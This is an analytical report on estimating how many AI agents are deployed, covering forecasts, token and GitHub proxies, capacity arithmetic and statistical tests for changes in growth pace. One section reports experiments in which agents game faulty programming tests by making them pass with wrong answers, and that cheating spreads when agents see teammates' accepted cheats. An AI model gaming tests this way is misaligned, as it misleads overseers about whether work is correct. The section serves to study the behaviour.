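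In April 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that the average Global Fortune 500 company would have over 150,000 agents in use by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. That is at least a 10,000-fold increase in three years, which would require the number to double about every 2.7 months.

*Gartner sees untamed growth in agentic AI* (2026) attributes the figure of 150,000 agents to a Gartner survey, but a survey can't count agents that don't exist yet. Gartner's announcement doesn't explain its method, so we can't assume the figure extrapolates a measured trend. Companies in this group often employ more than 100,000 people, so 150,000 agents would mean roughly one per employee, which is plausible if office software lets everyone make their own. The starting figure of 15 seems more like a count of large projects that an IT department would know about. If the definition of an agent widened between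 the two dates, much of the 10,000-fold growth would come from that change.

Microsoft's registry offers a partial check on the forecast. The forecast implies about 75 million agents across the 500 companies, and organisations of all kinds had registered 50 million by November 2026. The forecast is therefore not absurd as a count of registered agents, although nobody outside Microsoft knows how many of the 50 million belong to the largest companies. It would be much harder to defend as a count of agents running at once. If a company's 150,000 agents each ran for 45 seconds a day, an average of about 78 would be running at any moment.

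In July, Gartner (2026) predicted that agents would outnumber salespeople ten to one by 2028, but that fewer than 40% of salespeople would say agents had made them more productive.

The third forecast, which Gartner made in June 2025, is that companies will cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value and inadequate risk controls. The only survey result in Gartner's announcement is from a January 2025 poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, 19% of whom said their organisation had made significant investments in agents. The poll has no data on cancellations, so the 40% appears to be a judgement by Gartner's analysts.

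Part of the reasoning is now out of date. Gartner argued that models were not mature enough to pursue complex business goals or follow nuanced instructions over time, but models have improved greatly since June 2025. The concern about value has held up better. In October 2026, Gartner found that an AI use case still had only a one-in-five chance of success and that 13% of CIOs reported significant or transformational value from AI (Gibson, 2026, *'Volume is not value' when it comes to AI*).

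However, companies don't always cancel unsuccessful projects. Gartner advises CIOs to eliminate "zombie AI" projects, which keep consuming resources without delivering anything. The forecast could therefore prove wrong because companies are too slow to cancel bad projects. With a year left, there is no published cancellation rate to compare with the forecast.

The number of agents could grow quickly even if companies cancel as many projects as forecast. A company that starts 100 projects and cancels 45 still has 55 more projects than before, and one successful project may run more agents than all the cancelled ones combined.

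### Why density matters beyond volume

Agents compete for the same people's attention and often read each other's work, so doubling their number does not simply double the work, the cost and the mistakes.

If each agent asks its supervisor a question every 20 minutes and each answer takes two minutes, ten agents fully occupy one supervisor. With an eleventh, questions arrive faster than the supervisor can answer them, so agents wait longer and longer or the supervisor starts approving requests without reading them.

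Experiments published in November 2026 provide good evidence of the second effect. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so a correct program would fail it. Vaid told the agents not to write code aimed at specific tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing a program that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

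To see whether cheating spreads, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each. Each agent could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters on the problem where cheating took hold rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

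Cheaters may have clustered for other reasons, so the comparison between 44% and 2% doesn't prove by itself that neighbours caused the cheating. Vaid's smaller experiments are stronger evidence because they changed only what agents saw. When a record of teammates' work included one cheat marked as accepted, the share of agents that cheated rose from 44% to 96% for one OpenAI model and from 9% to 86% for another.

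Team size alone had almost no effect on cheating. When the shared record was empty, none of 155 agents in teams of 7 cheated, and 2 of 159 did in teams of 256. A company that runs 256 agents on separate jobs therefore has little reason to worry about cheating spreading, but one that runs 20 agents on shared code might have more. For this risk, the number of agents matters less than how many others can see each agent's work, which none of the company counts or surveys above measure.

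Checking the results does not reliably stop agents from copying cheats. In one experiment an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat copied it, even though it was nearly always labelled as rejected. Warnings worked better if they came before the record marked the cheat as accepted. After a warning from an honest teammate, 20% of agents cheated if the record hadn't labelled the cheat, but 82% did if it had already marked the cheat as accepted. Late warnings are a particular problem at high density, because many agents may have read an accepted cheat before a person notices it.

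The size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The network experiment used only one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and no agent in the networks cheated on a second problem. Every task was a programming problem with a deliberately faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The 44% is therefore not an estimate of how often agents cheat in real companies. But testing agents one at a time can miss the problem, since GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in only 7% of cases when it worked alone.

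Even the size of this study depends on how one counts agents. Vaid reports 20,111, but counts an agent again in every round of an experiment. The network experiment had 2,292 agents over four rounds and adds 9,167 to the total. Counting each agent once would reduce the study's total to roughly 12,400.

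## Indirect measures: tokens, computing capacity and public traces

Companies record what agents consume and leave behind, even where nobody counts the agents themselves. Model providers know how many tokens they process, GitHub knows which accounts propose changes to a program, and website operators know which pages their visitors load. Estimating the number of agents from any of these records requires at least one assumption, which is usually much less reliable than the record.

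### Tokens processed

An agent sends the model a new request at every step, so more agent work generally means more tokens. Google and OpenAI sometimes disclose how many tokens pass through their APIs. Google's figures are more useful because they come out every quarter:

| Quarter | Tokens per minute through Google's API | Growth on the quarter before |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 7 billion | — |
| Q4 2025 | over 10 billion | at least 43% |
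| Q1 2026 | 16 billion | up to 60% |
| Q2 2026 | 22 billion | 38% |
| Q3 2026 | nearly 32 billion | about 40% |

Google gave the two 2025 figures on an earnings call. The next two come from *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026), and the last from *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). The total grew about 4.6-fold over the whole year, a doubling time of 5.5 months. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bests Google in Race for Consumer AI Token Consumption*, OpenAI's API was processing 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025, 20 times as many as two years earlier, which is a doubling time of 5.6 months.

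Chatbots, translation and summaries use tokens too, so token counts don't measure agents alone, especially in the larger totals that Google publishes for all its products together. The Decoder gives 980 trillion tokens a month in June 2025 and 1.3 quadrillion that October, and PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* reports 3.2 quadrillion in 2026. At the rates for the first half of 2026, API traffic comes to only 0.7 to 0.95 quadrillion a month. Most of Google's tokens therefore came from elsewhere, presumably including the AI answers in its search engine. If Google showed those answers on more searches, the total would jump even if the number of agents stayed the same. The Decoder argues that the total mostly reflects computing effort, not real usage.

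Supply also limits the series. In July, Pichai told investors that Google was still "supply constrained", meaning customers wanted more than it could provide. If so, the growth rate partly measures how quickly Google installs chips, and demand from agents may have grown much faster.

A few people can also account for a great many tokens. Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026) reports that the heaviest user at OpenAI uses about 100 billion a month, or 1.2 trillion a year. Fewer than 500 of Google's cloud customers, many of them large companies, each processed more than 1 trillion in the year to July.

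### Why tokens and autonomy come apart

Token use can rise without any change in autonomy because models reason at greater length. Many newer models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, so a simple chat question can use thousands of tokens. XAGI Labs' *OpenRouter's State of AI* reports that reasoning models' share of tokens rose from zero to more than half on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models.

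Repeated context has an even larger effect on agents, because the whole history goes back to the model at every step. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and each step adds 1,000. Over *n* requests, the model reads

**total input = 10,000*n* + 1,000 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2**

The agent uses 145,000 tokens over 10 requests and 5.95 million over 100, which is 41 times as many tokens for ten times as many steps. Products that shorten the history, such as Codex, reduce this growth. Providers can also store text they have already processed, and OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists a separate price for such "cached" input. If a published total counts cached tokens in full, much of it could be the same text counted repeatedly.

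Falling prices also raise volume, because people start using AI for jobs that weren't worth paying for before. Many of those jobs, such as summarising every incoming email, don't need an agent.

Autonomy can also rise while tokens stay flat or fall. A programmer who stops approving each edit gives the agent more autonomy, but the agent reads and writes the same text. Better models may need fewer attempts, and so fewer tokens. In Anthropic's repeat of the Fermat proof, for example, the agents had no researcher directing them but wrote a third as many tokens.

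### Requests that end in a tool call

The share of requests that end in a tool call separates agents from chatbots better than token totals do. A provider can measure this share without reading anyone's conversation, because tool calls have a standard format. OpenRouter's data is useful because the company handles traffic for many competing models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) examines how people use models, based on 100 trillion tokens of that traffic.

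The share of requests that end in a tool call is easy to misread, though. An agent that makes *n* tool calls one at a time and then writes a closing message sends *n* + 1 requests, of which *n* end in a tool call. The share is 91% with 10 calls and 99% with 100. Once most traffic comes from agents, the share can therefore hardly rise further, however long their turns become.

The share of requests that end in a tool call exaggerates how common agents are when they are rare. Suppose users ask 100 chat questions and give agents 10 jobs, each needing 10 tool calls. That makes 210 requests, including a final answer for each job. Of these, 100, or 48%, end in a tool call, even though agents handled only 9% of what people asked for.

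The result also depends on which provider's data are used. OpenRouter's chief operating officer told SaaStr that companies increasingly use a leading model for planning and smaller, cheaper ones for tool calls. The leading model's provider would then see its share of tool calls fall even though the agents did the same work. OpenRouter's data cover both models, but its customers are unusual. XAGI Labs describes a strong bias towards role-play and puts Anthropic's share of tool-calling and coding requests at around 60%, so a change by one supplier could move the whole series. The share of tool calls alone also doesn't show whether a person was involved, unlike the API sample that Anthropic scored for autonomy.

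### Agents' traces on GitHub

Programmers use GitHub to store code and work on it together. A pull request is a proposal to add changes to a project. In March 2026, agents wrote the first draft of 17% of pull requests on the site. By September the share was over 40%, or 110 million pull requests, about six times as many as in March. The figures come from GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), as summarised in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started* (2026). GitHub says activity picked up around June, and mentions better models, better agent tools and more agents running in the cloud, without singling out a cause.

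Little's law can convert the number of pull requests into an average number of running agents, but only if we know how long an agent works on each one. A month with 110 million pull requests would imply about 25,000 running agents if each request took 10 minutes, and about 460,000 if each took three hours. GitHub's figures don't include this duration, and agents that do other kinds of work leave no pull requests.

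Agents don't seem to be inflating the count of pull requests by splitting work into tiny proposals. About 87% of agent-started pull requests change more than one file, compared with 79% of the others, according to *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026). But not all of this work is useful. Amplifying, which tracks coding agents' public output, found that about 68% of the pull requests from GitHub's own Copilot coding agent were merged.

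GitHub treats its figure as a minimum because it can only count agents it detects. A rough calculation suggests that it could be missing many. If 110 million was 40% of September's pull requests, the total was 275 million, and 165 million had no detected agent, up from about 90 million in March. Either people without agents nearly doubled their output in six months, or some of those 165 million came from agents that left no trace. Even if agents' true share in September was 45%, pull requests made without agents still rose by about two-thirds.

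In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched about 128,000 established software projects for traces of coding agents, such as instruction files written for agents and commits that name an agent as co-author. They checked roughly 1,200 of the traces they found by hand and identified nine clear mistakes. The method therefore produces few false positives, but it easily misses agents, for example when users have set Claude Code not to sign its commits.

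The researchers later ran the same search on about 12,800 newer projects. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) compares these with the established ones. Commits that seemed to be human added a median of 29 lines in the newer projects and 10 in the older ones. Robbes and colleagues consider such a large difference implausible if people wrote all these commits, and suspect that some came from undetected agents. Their suspicion is reasonable but unproven, because young projects may have larger commits whoever writes them.

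### Has the share of projects doubled?

Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. According to a footnote, the two figures cover different groups of projects. The estimate of 16 to 23% at the end of October is for established projects, and the higher figure is for projects created later.

Repeated searches of the established projects show slower growth:

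| Date of search | Established projects with traces of agents |
|---|---|
| Mid-October 2025 | 15 to 19% |
| 21 February 2026 | 22 to 29% |
| Early April 2026 | 26 to 33% |

The October estimate comes from *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026). The share rose by about three quarters in under six months. Some of the rise may reflect better detection, since the researchers' list of agents grew from just over 50 to 63.

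Among projects created after August 2025, at least 72% had traces of agent use by early April. Most new projects in the sample therefore use agents, while established ones are adopting them more gradually. But the sample probably overstates how common agents are in new projects generally. To qualify, a project needed at least 100 commits, 5,000 lines of code and 10 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark). A project less than eight months old is more likely to reach 100 commits if its developers use agents. Many of the new projects are also tools for AI agents, and the people who build such tools are the most likely to use agents themselves.

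A single trace is enough for a project to count as using agents, so the share of such projects doesn't measure how much work agents do. Robbes and colleagues also measured the proportion of commits that agents had helped with after a project adopted them. Among projects that used agents, this proportion exceeded 20% in 41% of the newer projects and 21% of the older ones. This is better evidence of heavy use, though it has the same problems with detection and sampling.

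Narrower GitHub series can move the other way. Amplifying counted 19,535 signed public commits by the Copilot coding agent in the week ending 18 October 2026, 12% fewer than the week before. The count may have fallen because users switched to another product, or to a version of Copilot that Amplifying counts separately. The agent's signed commits are a very small share of all GitHub commits, which totalled 7.38 billion in September.

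AI World tracks important open-source projects. Human-authored work in these projects rose from about 300,000 contributions to 400,000 in a few months, then fell for two months from March 2026. Across GitHub, pull requests without a detected agent grew strongly between March and September. Both findings may be right, because two months in a selected group of projects can easily differ from six months across the entire site.

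### Tool connectors and web traffic

*How are AI agents used?* (2026) examines 177,000 tools for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to other software. For example, a company might publish a tool that lets an agent search its product catalogue or place an order. The study tracks how many tools existed between November 2024 and February 2026, how often people downloaded them each month, and which ones let an agent take action. Unlike GitHub data, these data cover work well beyond programming.

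The study uses downloads as a proxy for use, but one download can lead to many tool calls or none. A company's automated tests might download the same tool a thousand times a day, while a tool that runs on its supplier's servers may need no download.

The number of published tools is a worse guide to how much tools are used, because AI has made tools easier to write. The study therefore has a separate series for tools that AI helped to write, which counts a tool's downloads only from the first detected sign of AI help. This series jumps when a popular older tool gets its first labelled AI contribution, even if use of the tool hasn't changed.

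The data on action tools are more relevant to autonomy. An agent that can only read a calendar has less freedom than one that can cancel meetings. Still, the software may ask a person to approve every cancellation, and a download count wouldn't reveal that.

Web traffic is even harder to interpret. Companies such as Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, can recognise automated visitors from their declared names, network addresses and behaviour. But these visitors also include search engines and programs that collect text for training AI, so total bot traffic is nearly useless as a count of agents. Visits that an AI makes in response to a user's request are more relevant, but an agent comparing hotels might load 60 pages where a person would load six, so traffic would rise tenfold for the same task. An agent that works through the user's own browser may look like a person, and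 a coding agent may hardly use the web.

### What computing capacity allows

Computing capacity limits how many agents can run at once:

**maximum agents running = available tokens per second / tokens per second per agent**

OpenAI's 6 billion API tokens a minute in October 2025 equal 100 million a second. That is what customers used, so OpenAI's full capacity was presumably higher. For the other input, 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), an estimate on a personal website, assumes that an "AI worker" writes 57.6 million tokens in a 160-hour month. That works out at 100 tokens a second. Changing this assumption tenfold in either direction gives:

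| Tokens per second per agent | Agents OpenAI's API traffic could support |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10 million |
| 100 | 1 million |
| 1,000 | 100,000 |

The bottom row is probably the most realistic for agents that work continuously. In Anthropic's repeat of the Fermat proof, each agent wrote about 20 tokens a second on average, but agents read far more than they write. If an agent reads 50 tokens for every one it writes (an invented ratio), it uses about 1,000 a second in total. At a ratio of 5, the same traffic would support about 800,000 agents.

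These numbers seem to contradict Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025). The study estimated that OpenAI had enough computing power for tens of millions of digital workers, though only on a narrow set of tasks. Epoch AI describes this as a speculative back-of-the-envelope calculation. Fighter's World explains in *How Many Digital Workers Could Future AI Deploy?* that the calculation divides the tokens OpenAI can produce in a day by the tokens a human worker processes in a day.

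Most of the gap comes from using that human worker as the unit. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 160,000 tokens. OpenAI's API handled 8.64 trillion tokens a day, as much as 54 million such readers. These inputs are not Epoch's, but they give the same order of magnitude as its estimate. An agent that uses 1,000 tokens a second around the clock processes as much text as 540 of these readers. The same computing capacity can therefore be counted as 100,000 such agents or 54 million "digital workers". Epoch's estimate measures how much text OpenAI's models could process, expressed in human workdays, not the number of agents running at once.

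01.me puts the number of AI workers worldwide in early 2026 at only 6.8 million. It assumes that each one writes 18 times as many tokens a month as the reader above would read, and that cloud companies keep half their capacity free for busy periods.

The number of agents that fixed hardware can run at once depends partly on how fast each agent runs. OpenAI's Fast mode runs one of its models up to 2.5 times faster. If every agent ran 2.5 times faster and total token output stayed the same, only 40% as many could run at once, but together they would do the same amount of work. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists an October 2026 report on how many agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027. That number is closer to deployment density than a count of digital workers is, but it still measures capacity, much of which will go to chatbots and other uses.

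### Which proxies agree

Several of the series have similar doubling times, even though they measure different things:

| Series | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API tokens | October 2023 to October 2025 | 5.6 months |
| Google API tokens | Q3 2025 to Q3 2026 | 5.5 months |
| All GitHub commits | September 2025 to September 2026 | under 5.2 months |
| Established GitHub projects with traces of agents | October 2025 to April 2026 | about 7 months |
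| Agent-started pull requests | March to September 2026 | 2.3 months |

The match between tokens and commits is encouraging, but neither series isolates agents, and the OpenAI figures cover earlier years. The share of projects, like the share of companies with agents in Gartner's survey, can't keep doubling.

Agent-started pull requests are the outlier, rising sixfold while Google's API tokens only doubled. Agents very likely did much more work on GitHub, because the total number of pull requests also grew about two and a half times. If agents' work had only become easier to detect, agent-started pull requests would have replaced others and the total would have stayed about the same. Easier detection may still explain part of the sixfold rise, since an agent running in the cloud often opens its own pull request, whereas the work of an agent on a laptop may appear under the programmer's name.

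Estimates of the number of agents running are compatible only because they are so imprecise. GitHub's September figures imply between 25,000 and 460,000 agents, depending on how long each pull request takes. Google's API traffic that quarter could have supported about 530,000 agents, each using 1,000 tokens a second, if agents had accounted for all of it.

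## How to tell a change of pace from steady growth

Quarterly growth in Google's API tokens ranged from 38% to about 60% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. An analyst could read those figures as a winter surge, a later slowdown, or steady growth with some noise. Statistical tests can help analysts choose between these readings if they know what each kind of growth looks like in the data.

### The shapes growth can take

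A quantity that grows exponentially doubles in a fixed time *T*. On a chart with a linear scale, it always seems to have just taken off. If the number of agents a company runs doubles every six months, the last six months account for half the height of the chart and the last year for three quarters, whether the chart ends in 2024 or 2026. An exponential has no inflection point, because it bends upwards everywhere.

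On a logarithmic scale, each doubling takes up the same height, so steady growth is a straight line and any change of pace bends it.

| Shape | Formula | On a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | *y* = *y₀* × 2^(*t*/*T*) | A straight line |
| Logistic | *y* = *K* / (1 + *e*^(−*r*(*t* − *t₀*))) | Straight at first, then bending towards flat |
| Trend break at date *s* | log₂ *y* = *a* + *bt* + *d* × max(0, *t* − *s*) | Two lines of different slope that meet |
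| Level jump at date *s* | log₂ *y* = *a* + *bt*, plus *c* from *s* onwards | Two parallel lines with a step between them |
| Hyperbolic | *y* = *A* / (*t₁* − *t*) | A curve that keeps getting steeper |

The logistic curve has an inflection point at half its ceiling *K*, which marks a slowdown rather than a take-off. The quantity gains more each month than the month before until that point, and less each month afterwards. Its percentage growth rate, *r*(1 − *y*/*K*), falls from the start and has halved by the inflection point.

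A trend break and a level jump can look the same for months. Suppose a quantity has been doubling every seven months. If it suddenly doubles and then resumes its old pace, it stays one doubling above the old trend. If its doubling time instead falls to three and a half months, it is also one doubling above the old trend after seven months, but two above after fourteen.

Hyperbolic growth is faster than exponential because the growth rate rises with the quantity. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before (12 months, then 6, then 3), and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date, *t₁*, so no real quantity can follow the curve to the end. World GDP over the last 10,000 years fits this pattern, according to the LessWrong post *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the time horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than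 a linear or hyperbolic one.

### Fitting one line or two

Suppose a tester measures a new model every two months. The doubling time is 7 months at first and then falls to 3.6 months. Models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of half a doubling, a factor of about 1.4. The tester has results for six models before the change and six after.

The tester takes logarithms to base 2, fits a single straight line, and adds up the squared distances between the line and the points. Call that sum SSE₁. The next step is to fit two lines that join at the suspected date, which gives SSE₂. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, since they can have the same slope. The F statistic measures whether the improvement is larger than an extra parameter would usually produce by luck:

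***F* = [(SSE₁ − SSE₂) / *k*] / [SSE₂ / (*n* − *m*)]**

Here *n* is the number of models, *m* is the number of parameters in the two-line fit, and *k* is how many more parameters it has than the single-line fit. Suppose SSE₁ is 2.89 and SSE₂ is 2.25. The two-line fit has three parameters (a starting level and two slopes), one more than the single line, so *F* = 0.64 / (2.25/9) = 2.56. Steady growth would produce an *F* above 5.1 about one time in twenty, so 2.56 is not unusual. This is a version of the Chow test. The standard version doesn't require the lines to meet, so it also detects sudden jumps in level.

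Another method is to add a fixed penalty for each parameter. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, is *n* × ln(SSE/*n*) + *p* × ln *n*, where *p* is the number of parameters, and a lower score is better. In the example, the second line lowers the first term by 12 × ln(2.89/2.25) = 3.0 and raises the penalty by ln 12 = 2.5, so two lines score slightly better than one. But if the tester found the date by looking at the data, the date is a parameter too. The penalty then rises by 5.0, and the single line scores better.

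If two joined lines fit the data better than one, that wouldn't prove that the change was sudden, either. They would fit better even if growth followed a smooth upward curve, so the tester should compare them with a curve as well.

### The price of searching for the date

The Chow test is valid for a date chosen in advance, such as a product launch. But people tend to look at a chart and test the date where it seems to bend. Noise makes every chart seem to bend somewhere, so testing that date finds far too many breaks.

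The sup-F test corrects for the search for a break date. It calculates *F* at every permissible date and compares the largest value with the largest values that steady series produce. For a single parameter, Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, gives a 1% threshold of 12.16, or a difference of about 3.5 standard errors, compared with about 2.6 for a date fixed in advance. The threshold differs for time trends, but the search still raises it.

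Even the corrected threshold can be too lenient in small samples. Hansen tested for a break in about 200 quarters of US GDP data, a much longer series than those of AI models. The standard tables gave a *p*-value of 0.008, meaning that a steady series would produce so strong a result less than 1% of the time. When Hansen used simulated series instead of the tables, the *p*-value rose to 0.106, which is not significant.

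*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is a good example of the whole procedure. It measures how well AI models design machine learning experiments, and its main measure is the computing time a model needs to match a human expert's score. Jaffe and Sherburn looked for a trend break among 17 leading models. They fitted separate lines before and after every release date with at least three models on each side, and calculated *F* for each date. They then repeated the search on 3,000 artificial series with no break. The largest *F* for the main measure was 26.5, and fewer than one in 1,000 artificial series reached that value.

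Jaffe and Sherburn's second measure was the final score from the same runs. Its largest *F* was 7.2. The standard formula, which assumes the date was chosen in advance, gives a *p*-value of about 0.008 for 17 models, so an analyst who relied on it would have reported a second break. But 12% of the artificial series had a peak at least that high, so they kept a single trend for that measure.

The date of a break is often less certain than its existence. On the main measure, the best estimate was December 2025, but when Jaffe and Sherburn resampled their tasks and runs, only 48% of the samples put the break there. The date is even less certain in Hansen's GDP series, where the estimate was the end of 1980. One method gave a 90% interval of three years, while another gave an interval of thirty years that didn't include the estimate. We would expect a date this poorly defined if the break were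 weak or didn't exist.

A series can also have several breaks. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, review Bai and Perron's methods for finding the best set of dates for any chosen number of breaks. A test for one break can miss a temporary surge, because growth returns to its earlier rate. Casini and Perron recommend first testing for no breaks against any number up to a limit (five is usually enough), then estimating how many there are. They also warn that finding breaks one at a time works for many kinds of data but can fail for breaks in a linear trend, such as a change in growth rate on a logarithmic scale.

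All these tests can go wrong when errors are correlated. If one successful product lifts a company's agent count for a year, twelve monthly figures provide much less evidence than twelve independent ones would. In the extreme case, every shock is permanent, and the series wanders in a way that looks like repeated breaks in trend even though its average growth rate never changes. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, lists tests that distinguish such wandering from real breaks among the three major advances of the preceding fifteen years.

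Bayesian change-point models estimate how probable a break is given the data, which is a more natural question. The analyst assigns a probability to a break having occurred and spreads it over the possible dates and sizes. This automatically corrects for searching over many dates and sizes, because most of them fit badly and lower the average. If the data are 20 times as probable with a break as without one, a 10% initial belief in a break should rise to about 69%, and a 50% belief to about 95%. The result therefore depends on the starting belief, which analysts ought to publish. It also depends on a sound model of the errors. Li (2004), in *A Quasi-Bayesian Analysis of Structural Breaks*, used a related method to date changes in China's output and productivity, and found that its criterion was valid only among models with well-behaved residuals.

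### How late a break can be confirmed

In the tester's example, the old slope is 1/7 = 0.143 doublings a month and the new one is 1/3.6 = 0.278, a difference of 0.135. The standard error of each slope is the scatter divided by the square root of the summed squared distances of the release dates from their average. For six models two months apart, that sum is 70:

**standard error of each slope = 0.5 / √70 ≈ 0.060**

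**standard error of the difference = √2 × 0.060 ≈ 0.085**

**0.135 / 0.085 ≈ 1.6 standard errors**

Although the growth rate has nearly doubled, the slopes are only 1.6 standard errors apart a year later. With twelve models on each side, the sum is 572 and the standard error of the difference is 0.030, so the slopes are about 4.6 standard errors apart.

| Models on each side | Time since the break | Slopes apart, in standard errors |
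|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 months | 1.6 |
| 8 | 16 months | 2.5 |
| 10 | 20 months | 3.5 |
| 12 | 24 months | 4.6 |

If the threshold is 3.5 standard errors, confirming a change of pace takes about 20 months. By then the quantity has grown 47-fold, compared with sevenfold under the old trend. Anyone who has to plan for the faster pace, such as a regulator or a company buying computing capacity, can't reasonably wait for the test. Failing the test after one year also doesn't show that growth is steady. With six models, the new doubling time could plausibly be from 2.5 to 6.3 months.

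With a longer history, the tester can detect a change sooner. If there were 24 models from before the break instead of six, the estimated change after six new models would be about 3.3 standard errors. This assumes that the old and new trend lines join, so that the new models' height above the old trend counts as evidence of a faster pace. If the tester also allows for a jump in level, the figure is only 2.2. Halving the scatter would double every figure in the table. Measuring more often helps less than it seems to, because a company's agent counts on Monday and Tuesday reflect mostly the same customers and product. Casini and Perron note that analysing several series together can make the estimates much more precise if the series broke at the same time.

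A recent change of pace is the hardest to test for. Hansen recommends not searching for a break date in the first or last 15% of a series, because estimates there are misleading. For 24 models released two months apart, that excludes roughly the last seven months. A separate test for the end of a series compares the newest errors with those in every earlier stretch of the same length, but with three new models and twelve earlier ones, there are only ten earlier stretches to compare.

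Accelerations can be detected sooner if people accept more false alarms. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined many benchmarks into one capability scale and simulated a sudden doubling in the pace of progress. Their method usually detected it within two to three months. They simulated dozens of models a year, compared with six in the example above. The alarm went off whenever the second slope exceeded the first by a set factor, without testing whether the difference could be due to chance. Under simulated steady progress, it still went off 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% in the worst conditions. If one period in five contained a real acceleration and the method caught every one, only about 40% of its alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues sensibly recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

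### Sizing a jump in years of progress

A significance test shows whether chance could explain a change, but it doesn't measure the change's size. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology, measures the size of a jump by how long the old trend would have taken to produce it. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a quantity that had been growing by two units a year, stood at 600 units five years ago, and is now at 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

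For exponential growth, the same calculation uses doublings:

**size of jump = *T* × log₂(*y₂*/*y₁*) − time elapsed**

If the number of agents a company runs had been doubling every 7 months and then rose from 100 to 800 in 5 months, those three doublings would have taken 21 months at the old rate, so the jump put the company 16 months ahead of its earlier trend. This is easier to interpret than "up 700%", which would be a huge jump in a slow-growing field and a modest one in a fast-growing field. A period of little growth before the gain doesn't inflate the figure, because the method subtracts the time that has passed.

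AI Impacts calls a jump substantial if it equals at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and large if it equals at least a hundred. Those thresholds suit the history of ships and explosives but are too high for AI agents. At a doubling time of 7 months, a ten-year jump would mean growing more than 100,000-fold at once, so months are a better unit. AI Impacts also labels a discontinuity "robust" only if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the jump surprising. Few data series on agent use are long enough to establish such a trend.

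AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated in 2020) lists ten events that produced robust jumps equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, and 53 that produced smaller or less robust ones. The list can't show how common such jumps are, because the researchers looked for technologies that people already thought had advanced abruptly.

The method measures the size of a jump but doesn't determine whether the growth rate has changed for good. To judge that, AI Impacts generally starts a new trend at the third point that fits a faster pace. That may be reasonable for clean historical records, but three points are far too few for models with a scatter of half a doubling.

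### Breaks that come from the measurement

The tests above check whether the numbers changed pace, but they can't show whether the cause was a real change in growth or a change in how it was measured.

A change of test can be mistaken for a change of pace. When METR replaced its task suite in January 2026, the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because estimates fell for early models and rose for recent ones. METR didn't rerun models from before 2023, so its longer series joins old estimates to new ones. The overall doubling time stayed the same, but the trend became slightly less straight, so the change of tasks could account for part of any bend near the join. The best precaution is to run both tests on the same models for a while, as METR did, and look for a break in each series separately.

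Changes in the sample can have the same effect. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available and others were too far behind the leaders to matter. Suppose a tester who used to measure every release starts to measure only the best, and the best score twice the average. The series doubles, which would have taken seven months at the old pace, even though no model has improved. An influx of new users can similarly distort averages of autonomy.

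Growth looks slower than it is when scores approach a test's maximum. An agent whose success rate goes from 80% to 90% to 95% halves its failures each time, yet its gains shrink from ten percentage points to five. If the tester then switches to a harder test, progress seems to speed up again. Analysts can reduce this distortion by plotting the odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), on a logarithmic scale. That doesn't help once a model passes nearly every task, which is why METR had to build longer tasks.

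The best-known dispute about false breaks concerns all-or-nothing scoring. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In its examples, scores stayed near chance as models grew, then rose steeply.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring had created the jumps. Errors compound over the tokens of an answer just as they do over an agent's steps. If each token is right with probability *p* and all *L* must be right, then

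**accuracy ≈ *p*^*L***

This treats errors as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge isn't strictly true. For an answer of ten tokens:

| Chance that each token is right | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
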